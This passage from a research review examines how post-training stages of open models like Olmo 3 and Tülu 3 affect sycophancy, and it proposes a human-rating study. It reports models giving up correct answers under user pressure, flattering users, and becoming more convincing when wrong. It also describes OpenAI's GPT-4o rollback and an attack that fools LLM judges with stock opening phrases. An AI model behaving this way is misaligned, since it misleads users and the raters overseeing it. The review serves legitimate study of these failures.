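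| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.39 to 0.68 | 0.26 to 0.56 |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 0.35 to 0.29 | 0.25 to 0.29 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.13 to 0.23 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.20 to 0.13 | 0.23 to 0.15 |

The smaller models all became easier to sway on facts, while the larger ones changed less or became firmer. Under the same planted-verdict design, post-training made Olmo 3 7B Instruct less sycophantic about moral accounts but more sycophantic about factual claims.

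The moral result for this model has a further weakness. From DPO onwards, planting a verdict and then asking for a final answer made Olmo 3 7B Instruct less likely to give that verdict. Capitulation is the extra abandonment beyond the neutral rate, so a model that already abandons many verdicts without pressure has less room to score highly. The order of the two options in the prompt also strongly affected its answers after a neutral remark. Huang and Cai average over both orders, which removes this bias from the mean, but the model's moral verdicts were still unstable before the user applied any pressure.

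A planted verdict also differs from an answer the model chose. The researchers plant both verdicts, so one of the two usually contradicts what the model would have said. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of this on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using the same moral accounts. Huang and Zhang replayed conversations in which the assistant's first verdict was one the model rarely gave. When the user then stated a contrary opinion, nine of the ten models in the main comparison dropped the verdict 32.5 to 76.8 points more often than without that opinion. This happened almost regardless of what the user said, so Huang and Zhang read it mostly as a return to the model's usual answer. Some of the yielding that Huang and Cai measured is probably also a return to the usual answer, and the neutral remark removes only the part that would happen without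 pressure.

Planted verdicts also lack the reasons that most assistant answers include. This seems to matter less. When Huang and Zhang planted a verdict with a rationale the model had written, the rationale reduced the effect of an opposing opinion by only 3.1 points on average, although the reduction was larger for some models.

The kind of pressure can matter as much as the kind of question. In Huang and Zhang's comparison, the models that yielded most to a stated opinion were not the ones that yielded most to a bare challenge, and the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.01). Huang and Cai's headline figures use stated opinions, while the large rise at DPO came from objections that named no answer, so even an exact repeat of one test could disagree with the other.

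Finally, a moral account has no verified answer, so a changed verdict can't be classed as a correction or an error, unlike the changed answers in Yang and colleagues' rebuttal test. This distinction matters on arithmetic problems, where Huang and Zhang found that one model recalculated under pressure and corrected itself while another gave up correct answers without showing any work. A single rate of changed answers would not distinguish these two models. Huang and Cai tested the factual claims at only 36 checkpoints, so their record of pretraining rests almost entirely on moral accounts. It can be used to find when models began to follow users, but not how many correct answers they gave up by doing so.

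## How to rate every stage of a released lineage

No published study appears to have asked people to rate answers from every stage of an OLMo or Tülu lineage and then compared their ratings with verified answers. The sycophancy studies cover the stages without using human raters, while Wen and colleagues used raters on models they trained themselves. A study combining the two is feasible because the checkpoints are public and the rating would take a few hundred hours.

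### The closest existing study

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked whether a model's explanation helps a reader tell a right answer from a wrong one. They tested OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3.1 8B, an update of Tülu 3 8B, at four stages: base, after SFT, after DPO and final. At each stage, three small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each judged every answer twice, once with the explanation and once without it.

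Zhu and colleagues sorted the answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the rater had judged it correctly without the explanation. Their measure is the rater's accuracy with the explanation, averaged over the four groups. This average hardly follows the model's own accuracy. From SFT to DPO, it rose in six of the eight combinations of model and test, mostly because raters recognised more of the correct answers.

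Only two of the four groups contain wrong answers, and those two show a different trend. The table gives the share of wrong answers that the raters accepted, calculated from the published scores with both groups weighted equally.

| Model and test | After SFT (%) | After DPO (%) | Final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3.1 8B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.6 | 28.7 | 25.7 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B, MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 23.8 | 27.6 | 26.2 |
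| Tülu 3.1 8B, MMLU | 40.6 | 43.2 | 42.3 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 30.0 | 34.0 | 31.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B, GSM8K | 26.6 | 30.9 | 32.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B, MATH500 | 18.2 | 19.9 | 19.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B, MMLU | 33.7 | 35.4 | 33.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B, MMLU-Pro | 23.5 | 28.1 | 25.0 |

The raters accepted more wrong answers after DPO in all eight rows, by about four points on average, and then accepted fewer after the last stage in seven of those rows. Zhu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes every response more fluent, which removes cues that would have exposed the errors.

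The evidence is weaker than the consistent direction implies. Zhu and colleagues report the balanced measure for the final Tülu model on GSM8K in three places, as 0.839, 0.788 and 0.757. That spread is larger than the fall from 0.854 to 0.823 at the DPO stage. They used 200 questions per test, so a model that gets 82% right has only about 36 wrong answers to divide between two groups. Each stage also has its own set of wrong answers, so the errors that remain after DPO may be on harder questions.

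People rated answers only as a check on the LLM raters. Nineteen students judged 40 answers to MATH500 problems, and the comparison did not separate the answers by training stage. An older data set, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Tulu Human Evaluation*, records whether people found the responses of four language models acceptable on 332 prompts. Those judgments are approval in the sense used here, but they date from the first Tülu release and do not cover the successive stages of a lineage.

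### Lineages and checkpoints

Olmo 3 7B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B are useful to compare because they are similar in size and went through the same kinds of training stage, but their preference data differ. GPT-4o chose Tülu 3's preference pairs, while about half of Olmo 3's came from delta learning. In the sycophancy tests, the DPO stage usually raised capitulation in Olmo 3 and lowered it in Tülu 3. Rating both would show whether the false positive rate also rises in Olmo 3 and falls in Tülu 3. That result would not prove that the preference data caused the difference, because the base models and example responses differ too. Blank and colleagues trained the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint on Olmo 3's pairs, and rating the answers of a model trained that way would test the effect of the preference data directly.

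Each lineage needs four checkpoints: base, SFT, DPO and final. Olmo 3's Think SFT model could be a fifth, since the Instruct model's fine-tuning starts from it.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) is a good example of how to track model versions. This pre-registered study tests whether post-training makes models invent more references, and covers the stages of OLMo 2 and of Tülu 3 at 8B and 70B. The researchers fixed every checkpoint to a commit, an identifier for one exact version of the files. They used dated versions of closed models, and when a developer retired one during the experiment, they ran the old and new versions and reported them separately. A rating study needs the same care with its LLM judge, because an unannounced update to the judge between rating the SFT answers and the DPO answers could look like an effect of training.

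With two lineages, three steps in each and several subjects, some rises will appear by chance. Researchers should therefore pre-register the main comparison before they collect any ratings, and the step from SFT to DPO is the obvious choice.

### Questions that raters can't settle alone

The questions need verified answers and should be new enough that they can't be in any checkpoint's training data. They should also be hard for the raters to answer unaided, because otherwise the model's explanation won't affect whether they accept its answer.

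Zhu and colleagues' students judged 83.6% of answers correctly when they saw only the final answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation. With 152 verdicts in each condition, the difference is well within chance. The students had passed a mathematics test and could apparently solve most problems themselves, so a persuasive explanation had little effect on them. Raters depend more on what the model writes when the questions involve long reading passages or specialised facts. A small group of raters who see answers without explanations would show whether the questions are hard enough.

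If the questions come with passages, the models have to receive them in full. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll showed how much damage hidden truncation can do. The questions should also ask for a short free answer or offer at least four options, to limit lucky guesses.

If an LLM grades the answers, the measure of correctness can partly become another measure of approval. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable checkers in reinforcement learning, reports that an LLM verifying MATH500 solutions accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. Zhu and colleagues avoid most of this problem. A program compares the model's answer with the reference answer, and if they do not match, GPT-5.2 extracts the final answer and decides whether the two are mathematically equivalent, which is much easier than judging a whole solution. People should still check a sample of the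 cases that the program couldn't settle.

### Producing the answers

Every checkpoint answers the same questions with the same instructions, sampling temperature and length limit. The limit has to be high because DPO can change the length of a model's answers, and an answer cut off in mid-sentence looks wrong to a rater regardless of its content.

Base models need separate treatment because they may not respond in the expected form. This probably explains some of the increase in Zhu and colleagues' tests, where the base model behind Tülu 3.1 solved 32% of GSM8K problems and the SFT model solved 66%. It is better to give the base model a few worked examples from outside the test, use plain User and Assistant lines, and cut the output where the model starts writing the user's next message. If the model still gives no answer, researchers should record that as a separate outcome, since counting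 it as a wrong answer would lower the false positive rate at the base stage.

The format would still change between base and SFT. To measure its effect, researchers can run the SFT checkpoint twice, once with plain lines and worked examples and once in its normal chat format. If raters accept 35% of its wrong answers in the plain format and 45% in the chat format, a ten-point rise between base and SFT could come from the format alone.

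Length and formatting are harder to deal with, because they may be how DPO makes wrong answers more convincing. Rewriting every answer to the same length and style changes how well raters can judge. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite answers as numbered steps, in formal prose, or more concisely. On GSM8K, all three styles lowered the balanced measure for all three models, by up to 0.080 for the concise version. Selecting the shortest of five responses on MATH500 lowered it by 0.104 for Tülu 3.1 but raised it by 0.051 for OLMo 2.

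It is better to show raters the answers as the model wrote them and account for length in the analysis. A regression that predicts approval from training stage alone estimates the total effect on raters. Adding length and amount of formatting as predictors estimates how much of that effect remains when both are equal. If wrong answers become ten points more convincing in the first analysis and two points in the second, length and layout account for most of the change, and a developer could reduce it with the kind of length filter that Ai2 applied to part of Olmo 3's pairs. A program can also remove headings and bold type from a random half of the answers, without changing the words, to test the effect of formatting directly.

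### Collecting the verdicts

As in Wen and colleagues' study, raters must not know which checkpoint wrote an answer or see the same question twice. Researchers should therefore remove any sentence in which the model names itself, mix the stages in random order, and give the four answers to each question to four different raters. Each rater should judge the same number of answers from each stage, so that raters who accept almost everything raise every stage's approval rate equally and don't bias the comparison.

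Zhu and colleagues' rating platform warned participants after three minutes and submitted their current choice after four. Participants marked each answer correct or incorrect before rating their confidence on a five-point scale, so nobody could avoid a verdict by choosing "unsure". A session of 17 answers was expected to take 45–50 minutes. The platform recorded when someone switched browser tabs, ended the session after three serious violations, and included one answer with an obvious error as an attention check.

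Some of these rules depend on the research question. Zhu and colleagues admitted only people who judged at least four of five competition problems correctly, and banned calculators and search engines. Strict screening selects raters who are harder to fool than most users, but a ban on searching makes them easier to fool. A study of ordinary users should screen only for attention. The rules have to be the same at every stage.

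Pay affects the confidence ratings. Wen and colleagues' scheme for programmers favoured full confidence even when an evaluator was undecided. A quadratic rule avoids this. The rater states a probability q that the answer is correct and receives a bonus proportional to

1 − (q − g)²,

where g is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Someone who thinks the answer has a 60% chance of being right can expect 0.75 of the full bonus for saying 50%, 0.74 for saying 75% and 0.60 for saying 100%. With steps of 25 points, the closest honest figure pays best.

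### How many answers to rate

The false positive rate depends only on wrong answers, so the number of wrong answers determines what the study can detect. To detect a rise from f₁ to f₂ with 80% power (an 80% chance of finding it if it is real) at the usual 5% significance level, each checkpoint needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)] / (f₂ − f₁)²

wrong answers. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before training in one of the question-answering set-ups. For a rise from 41% to 51%, the formula gives about 390.

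Raters who saw only wrong answers would soon notice, so the sample must also include correct ones. If half the answers are correct, each checkpoint needs 780 ratings and four checkpoints need 3,120. At three minutes each, that is 156 hours, close to the 150 hours of human work that Wen and colleagues report for their whole study. At 40 answers per person, the work would take 78 raters. At Wen and colleagues' rates for question answering, $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one, rating each lineage would cost between about $4,700 and $9,400.

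| Rise in false positive rate | Wrong answers per checkpoint | Hours for four checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 41% to 46% | 1,540 | 616 |
| 41% to 51% | 390 | 156 |
| 41% to 56% | 170 | 68 |
| 41% to 65% | 65 | 26 |

The last row is roughly the effect Wen and colleagues found with their task-specific reward. LLM ratings in Zhu and colleagues' study suggest an effect nearer the first row at the DPO stage. A study with 390 wrong answers per checkpoint would probably miss a rise of four or five points, so a null result from it should not count as evidence that preference training is harmless.

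The rated sample can be 50% correct even if the model's actual accuracy is different. Researchers can have a program grade the answers first, then pick equal numbers of right and wrong ones for people to rate, as Wen and colleagues did for most of their sample. For a model that is right 80% of the time, this avoids paying people to read four correct answers for every wrong one. The researchers then use the model's accuracy on all the questions to calculate approval and the gap.

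Rating answers to the same questions at every stage also reduces the number of questions needed. Some questions get approval whatever the answer, so verdicts on two answers to one question tend to agree. If the correlation between those verdicts is 0.3, the required number falls by about 30%, to roughly 275 questions that both checkpoints got wrong. If 35% of all questions fall in that group, the researchers need to start with nearly 800.

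Comparing the lineages takes more rating time. Suppose the false positive rate rises by ten points in Olmo 3 and not at all in Tülu 3. Showing that the two changes differ means comparing four rates instead of two, which requires about 770 wrong answers per checkpoint. Rating that many from each of only the SFT and DPO checkpoints of both models would take about 308 hours.

Two people should rate each answer in a further fifth of the set. This adds about 31 hours for each lineage of four checkpoints and shows how often people agree. Without that rate, the agreement between people and machines is hard to interpret.

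### LLM judges and reward models as further raters

An LLM judge or a reward model can rate the same answers for very little money. Comparing their ratings and the human ratings with verified answers would show whether the cheaper measures can replace people.

The usual way to measure agreement is *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which two raters agree and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance. In Zhu and colleagues' check, LLM judges that saw the explanation had a kappa of 0.50 with the students. Given only the final answer and no room to reason, their kappa was 0.07, and a short scratchpad raised it to 0.48.

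When the judges could see the explanation, the scratchpad raised their accuracy from 84.8% to 90.8%, compared with 80.9% for the students, but left their agreement with people at 0.49. A good judge for this purpose makes the same mistakes as people, and a more capable one may notice errors that people miss. Researchers should therefore choose the judge by its agreement with the raters, not by its accuracy.

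The judge should also come from outside the lineage. GPT-4o chose Tülu 3's preference pairs, so a rise in its approval at the DPO stage would mostly confirm that the training had worked. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 32B have the same problem as judges of Olmo 3. Their verdicts are still worth recording separately. If GPT-4o's approval of wrong answers rises by 15 points at Tülu 3's DPO stage and human approval rises by three, the model has learned to win GPT-4o's approval in ways that hardly affect people.

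Judges can respond to features that a human reader would ignore. *Checking the Checkers* describes an attack that uses single symbols or generic openings, such as the start of a reasoning passage. The attack raised the average false positive rate to 80.6% for Llama 3 70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. A model that picks up a stock opening phrase during DPO could accidentally win a judge's approval in the same way.

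A reward model produces a score, so researchers must choose a cut-off above which an answer counts as approved. They could set it so that the reward model approves as many SFT answers as people do, then keep it fixed for every other stage. Reward models may be stricter than LLM judges. In one test with deliberately corrupted wrong answers, AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of the wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. For a model that is right half the time, those rates give a gap of about −0.19, while the LLM verifier that accepted a third of wrong MATH500 answers would give +0.09. The rates come from different tests, but they show that two automatic raters can give gaps of opposite sign.

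Agreement between judges has to be measured at each stage, because training changes the text they read. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses Olmo 3's checkpoints to compare two LLM judging scales for detecting whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The two scales agreed on 86–91% of the base models' responses but only 37–47% after post-training. Kappa was low throughout, at about 0.09 for the base models and 0.03–0.06 later. The base models' high agreement came almost entirely from chance, since both scales gave most of those responses the lowest score, so raw agreement on a base model is not enough to validate a judge.

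*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) compares Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels of mathematical solutions with those of human experts, separately for models trained by two methods. Agreement was 88.4% for one and 87.9% for the other, so the judge did not favour either method. The same check across SFT, DPO and final checkpoints would take no extra time from raters, because people will already have judged every answer.

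If the judge and the people find a similar rise from SFT to DPO, the judge can do ratings that people don't have time for. It would be most useful for rating reruns, because Feng and colleagues found that reruns of one recipe can differ greatly in how often a model admits failure. Ten reruns of the DPO stage would therefore be more informative than one, but rating them all by hand would take about 390 hours.

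### From OLMo 2 to Olmo 3

Rating the final OLMo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B models would show whether the newer model has a larger gap between approval and correctness. It wouldn't explain any difference, because Ai2 changed the pretraining data, the example responses, the preference pairs and the judges between the two.

The preference data alone differ in several ways. For OLMo 2, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), some responses came from Ai2's own intermediate SFT checkpoints, and GPT-4o rated each response separately for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. These ratings were averaged into one score, so a false answer could still be preferred because of its other three ratings. For Olmo 3, Ai2 changed the judge and added delta learning.

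Comparing changes within each version removes some of the confounding between versions. If the false positive rate rises by four points at OLMo 2's DPO stage and by 12 at Olmo 3's, the eight-point difference arose during DPO, although the starting checkpoint could still be responsible. Separating the checkpoint's effect from the data's requires four DPO models, with each version's SFT checkpoint trained separately on each version's preference pairs. Ai2 has released two of them, and somebody would have to train the other two. If both SFT checkpoints become more misleading after training on the Olmo 3 pairs and neither does after training on the OLMo 2 pairs, the data are the likely cause.

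Newer models also make fewer mistakes, and those that remain tend to be on harder questions. Zhu and colleagues' raters judged GSM8K answers with and without an explanation. Of the wrong answers they rejected without an explanation, they also rejected 72% of OLMo 2's with one, but only 36% of Qwen3's. Qwen3 solved 98% of the problems, and its few errors may be better argued, on questions that anyone would find hard to judge, or correct answers marked wrong because of a mistaken answer key. Comparing only the questions that both versions got wrong controls for difficulty, and a person should check the answer key for those questions by hand.

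### What public votes can add

The largest public collection of human preferences comes from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which turns visitors' choices between two responses into a rating for each model. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) leaderboard included these models on 16 October 2025, before Olmo 3 came out.

| Model | Rating | Margin | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 1294 | ±6 | 15,042 |
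| Tülu 3 70B | 1269 | ±19 | 782 |
| OLMo 2 32B Instruct | 1258 | ±20 | 795 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 1219 | ±20 | 729 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1218 | ±6 | 13,590 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 70B | 1183 | ±16 | 1,422 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 1065 | ±17 | 1,477 |

A difference of D points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). The 193 points between the first OLMo 7B and OLMo 2 32B mean that voters would prefer the newer model about 75% of the time. The newer model is also more than four times as large, so the votes can't show how much of that preference came from a better recipe. The 11 points between Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 32B are well within the margins of error and correspond to a 52% win rate.

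Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, and voters rated them almost identically, but their verified scores differ. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Tülu 3.1 8B solved 88% of GSM8K problems and Llama 78%, while on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, Llama was right 55% of the time and Tülu 39%. The comparison is inexact because voters rated Tülu 3 and the tests used Tülu 3.1, but it illustrates that models people like equally can make quite different errors. We can't tell from the ratings whether voters failed to notice the errors on misconceptions or rarely asked about them.

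No SFT or DPO checkpoint of Tülu 3 or OLMo 2 appears on that leaderboard, so its votes can't be used to rate individual stages. Comparisons with larger companies' models are also biased. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies tested several versions privately and published only the best result, and it counts 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. If the ratings of 27 equally good versions varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average.

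Arena, as the site now calls itself, has released the full history of its leaderboards. For text models, the history includes ratings with and without *style control*, which adjusts for features such as length and formatting. The difference between a model's two ratings roughly indicates how much presentation influenced voters. Researchers could compare that difference across successive Ai2 models, but only finished ones.

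Individual votes are public too. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* introduced 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. *Arena 140K*, Stanford AIMS Lab's version of the collection, lists 128,287 comparisons among 53 models and reports that different pairs of models almost never share a prompt. The votes therefore can't be matched by question across pairs, and most come without a verified answer.

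The prompts are more useful than the votes. A researcher could select the prompts with checkable answers, determine the correct answers independently, and run the prompts on every checkpoint of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. Unlike exam problems, these would be questions that real users chose to ask. The collection has been public since 2025, so the researcher would first have to search each lineage's training data for the prompts. People could then compare the SFT and DPO answers side by side, as on the Arena site. Among the pairs with exactly one correct answer, the share of votes for the wrong answer would measure how often preference and correctness conflict.

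## How far the findings hold for closed frontier models

The stage-by-stage studies all used models whose checkpoints anyone can download. CNA notes that OpenAI and Anthropic neither release their models for download nor disclose the data and techniques behind them. Outsiders can test the finished assistants but not the training stages that produced them, so most public evidence about those stages comes from the laboratories' own papers and posts.

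### Early results from inside the laboratories

Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published an early comparison in 2022. They wrote the opinion questions that Yang and colleagues later used on open models. According to Yao and colleagues, Perez's team found that large pretrained models already agreed with the user, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency.

Other closed models gave different results. In 2023, a writer known as nostalgebraist reran the questions about language research on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user. The same year, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google found that the company's base PaLM models with 62 billion or more parameters were sycophantic, and that instruction tuning made them more so. These models are several generations old, but findings about where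 sycophancy begins clearly differ for closed models as well as open ones.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause of sycophancy in Anthropic's own training signal. They first tested five assistants, including Claude 2 and GPT-4. When a user doubted a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

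They then examined 15,000 pairs of responses from the preference data that Anthropic had collected from paid raters. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues fitted the model

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

where φᵢ is +1 if response A has more of feature i, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. Each αᵢ is the weight of a feature, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. The model predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win.

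No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six points, but optimisation can enlarge an advantage that is small in one comparison. A response that wins 56% of the time has a log-odds advantage of 0.24. Under the idealised formula of Shapira and colleagues, a model that agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time would do so 35% of the time if the optimisation strength β were 1, and 59% of the time if it were 5.

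Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the reward model used for Claude 2, both by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-N sampling*, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. As optimisation became stronger, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Best-of-N sampling also produced less truthful responses than it did when the same reward model was given a prompt in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. The reward model could therefore identify truthful responses better than its ordinary scores suggested.

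### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. By 27 April the company had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and describes the withdrawn model's responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

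According to OpenAI's longer post of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also saw cases in which memory of the user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory does so broadly.

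Changes that look safe one at a time can cause trouble together. Suppose the main reward scores corrections one point above agreement with a mistaken user, and each of two changes shifts the balance by 0.6 points toward agreement. Corrections still lead by 0.4 points with either change alone, but agreement leads by 0.2 with both. If the starting model agrees 30% of the time and β is 1, agreement after training would be 14% with neither change, 22% with either one and 34% with both.

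OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly measured approval, and none measured sycophancy. The offline evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reaction, a decision it later called wrong.

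The episode is the best public example of a closed model becoming more agreeable while an approval measure looked healthy. OpenAI published no measure of how often the users' preferred answers were right, so we can't calculate the size of the gap between approval and correctness. Its post also doesn't report an experiment that removed the changes one by one, so its explanation remains an early assessment.

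OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and would let problems such as hallucination, deception and personality block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised an optional early testing phase, more weight for hands-on testing, and better offline evaluations. OpenAI made these commitments within days of the rollback, so the posts don't show how well the new process worked.

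### Eleven closed models under pressure

In October 2026, Huang and Zhang tested eleven closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. In most of their tests, they replayed a model's own answer to a moral account, added one line from the user and asked for the answer again. A control replay omitted only that line. The table shows the increase in dropped answers over the control, in percentage points, for the four models whose responses differed most clearly by type of pressure.

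| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly doubts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

In the open models that Yao and colleagues tested, naming another answer had a much larger effect than a bare objection. The same was true of GPT-5 mini and Sonnet 5, but for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 the bare objection had the larger effect. The comparison is inexact because moral accounts differ from exam questions, but someone who used the open results to predict the most damaging kind of pressure would have been wrong about two of these four models.

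Average scores also don't show where a model is vulnerable. Huang and Zhang sampled each model's answer to every account 21 times without pressure. A stated opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on accounts where at least four of the 21 answers differed from the majority than on accounts where all 21 agreed. For Sonnet 5, the effect was 91.7 points on its ten least settled accounts and 25.5 points overall. Opus 5 did not move at any level of certainty. Even so, there were so many settled accounts that they contributed about half of the total effect for the three models most affected by opinions.

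To check correctness, the team also gave six of the models arithmetic problems that required tracking a small program. Pressure made Sonnet 4.6 more accurate, because it gave up wrong answers much more often than correct ones. It usually recalculated first, and the share of replies that showed numerical work rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% under four of the six polite objections. Pressure made Haiku 4.5 less accurate. It mostly switched without showing any work, and after a stated opinion it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points.

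These results cannot show where in training the differences arose. Most of the models also ran with reasoning off or at a minimum, while people often use frontier assistants with reasoning on.

Comparing successive releases of a closed model is no substitute for comparing its training checkpoints, because releases differ in far more than one training stage. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of several generations of Google's Gemini models, finds a correlation of 0.40 between sycophancy scores and factual errors. But one LLM judge assigned both scores in a single call, and 94% of the truthfulness scores were at the bottom of the error scale. The audit itself treats the correlation as a pattern within that one judge's scores.

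### What closed and open training share

OpenAI says it takes a pretrained base model, fine-tunes it on ideal responses written by people or existing models, and then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. Yang and colleagues call this general order a quasi-standard. A closed laboratory could therefore ask its model the same questions before and after each stage, as outsiders do with Olmo 3. It may also face the same problem of newer models picking up habits from responses written by older ones.

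Some results recur across many open models, which makes them less likely to be quirks of one training recipe. Yao and colleagues found that every post-trained checkpoint they compared gave in to a bare objection more often than its base model did. Huang and Cai found in multiple lineages that the questions a base model is weak on poorly predict which ones the released model will be weak on.

However, these lineages are only partly independent. SmolLM3 shares preference pairs with Tülu 3 and teacher models with Olmo 3, and several of the lineages start from the same Llama base. A result that repeats across lineages may therefore come from shared data or models that a particular closed developer never used.

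The open data don't support a simple extrapolation by size from 7 billion parameters to the frontier. Blank and colleagues observe that larger models often give in more, but in their own figures for OLMo 2, larger models give in less. On factual claims, post-training made the smaller Tülu 3 easier to sway and the larger one firmer. Among the closed models, Opus 5 held its answers on the moral accounts, while Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic sells as a small and cheap model, did not.

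### Who supplies the approval

The open recipes get nearly all their preferences from LLM judges or from the assumption that a larger model's response is better. Closed developers can also draw on paid raters and millions of users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined three sets of human preferences to find out how much this difference might matter. An LLM grader judged whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response endorsed it. On 299 examples, the grader matched the majority label of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

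In the table, the *agreement margin* is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response endorsed the user's claim more strongly than the other response did, minus the percentage in which it endorsed the claim less strongly.

| Preference data | Who chose | Agreement margin, all claims | Agreement margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Paid workers, as if the requests were their own | +10.6 | +3.4 |
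| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Across all claims, people preferred agreement only slightly, and often when the user was right. In all three sets, the most common outcome was that both responses agreed with the user equally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement. The result also qualifies the earlier analysis by Sharma and colleagues, which measured agreement with users' beliefs without separating valid beliefs from invalid ones.

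The figures for invalid claims are more worrying, because visitors to Chatbot Arena, who judge responses to their own prompts, favoured agreement far more than the paid workers did. That fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves, though the three sets also differ in their prompts and instructions. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings also come from people judging responses to their own prompts. In the Olmo 3 preference pairs, by contrast, the agreeing response usually lost when the user held a false belief. A closed developer that relies heavily on its users' ratings may therefore have preference data that favours agreement more than Olmo 3's did.

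LLM judges can also favour sycophantic responses. In a second experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 of 3,602 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge do so. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against scoring instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with the emphasised versions agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The experiment shows that scoring instructions can cause sycophancy, but it does not measure how often ordinary instructions do.

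### Stages and settings that open studies miss

A deployed assistant's behaviour depends on its system prompt and the context it is given, as well as its weights. OpenAI reduced sycophancy in GPT-4o in part by editing the system prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven points on average across 14 models. A conversation with a different person raised it too, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. The checkpoint studies test models without a user's profile or history, so they may underestimate how often a personalised product agrees with a mistaken user.

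Closed models can also go through more training stages than open ones. OpenAI reports five major updates to GPT-4o between May 2024 and the end of April 2025, each with new post-training and often many smaller adjustments. Open families typically release one SFT checkpoint, one preference checkpoint and one final model. Repeated updates create more points at which a gap between approval and correctness can open, and a closed model may not have a separate preference-training stage.

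Long reinforcement learning on *agentic* tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, is probably the largest omission. The open evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. Training the Olmo 3 base model on mathematics or code left its weak questions almost unchanged. But OLMo 2 32B acquired most of its pattern during RLVR, and Huang and Cai report that SmolLM3, K2 Horizon and the updated Apertus v1.5 acquired their patterns in their last stages of training.

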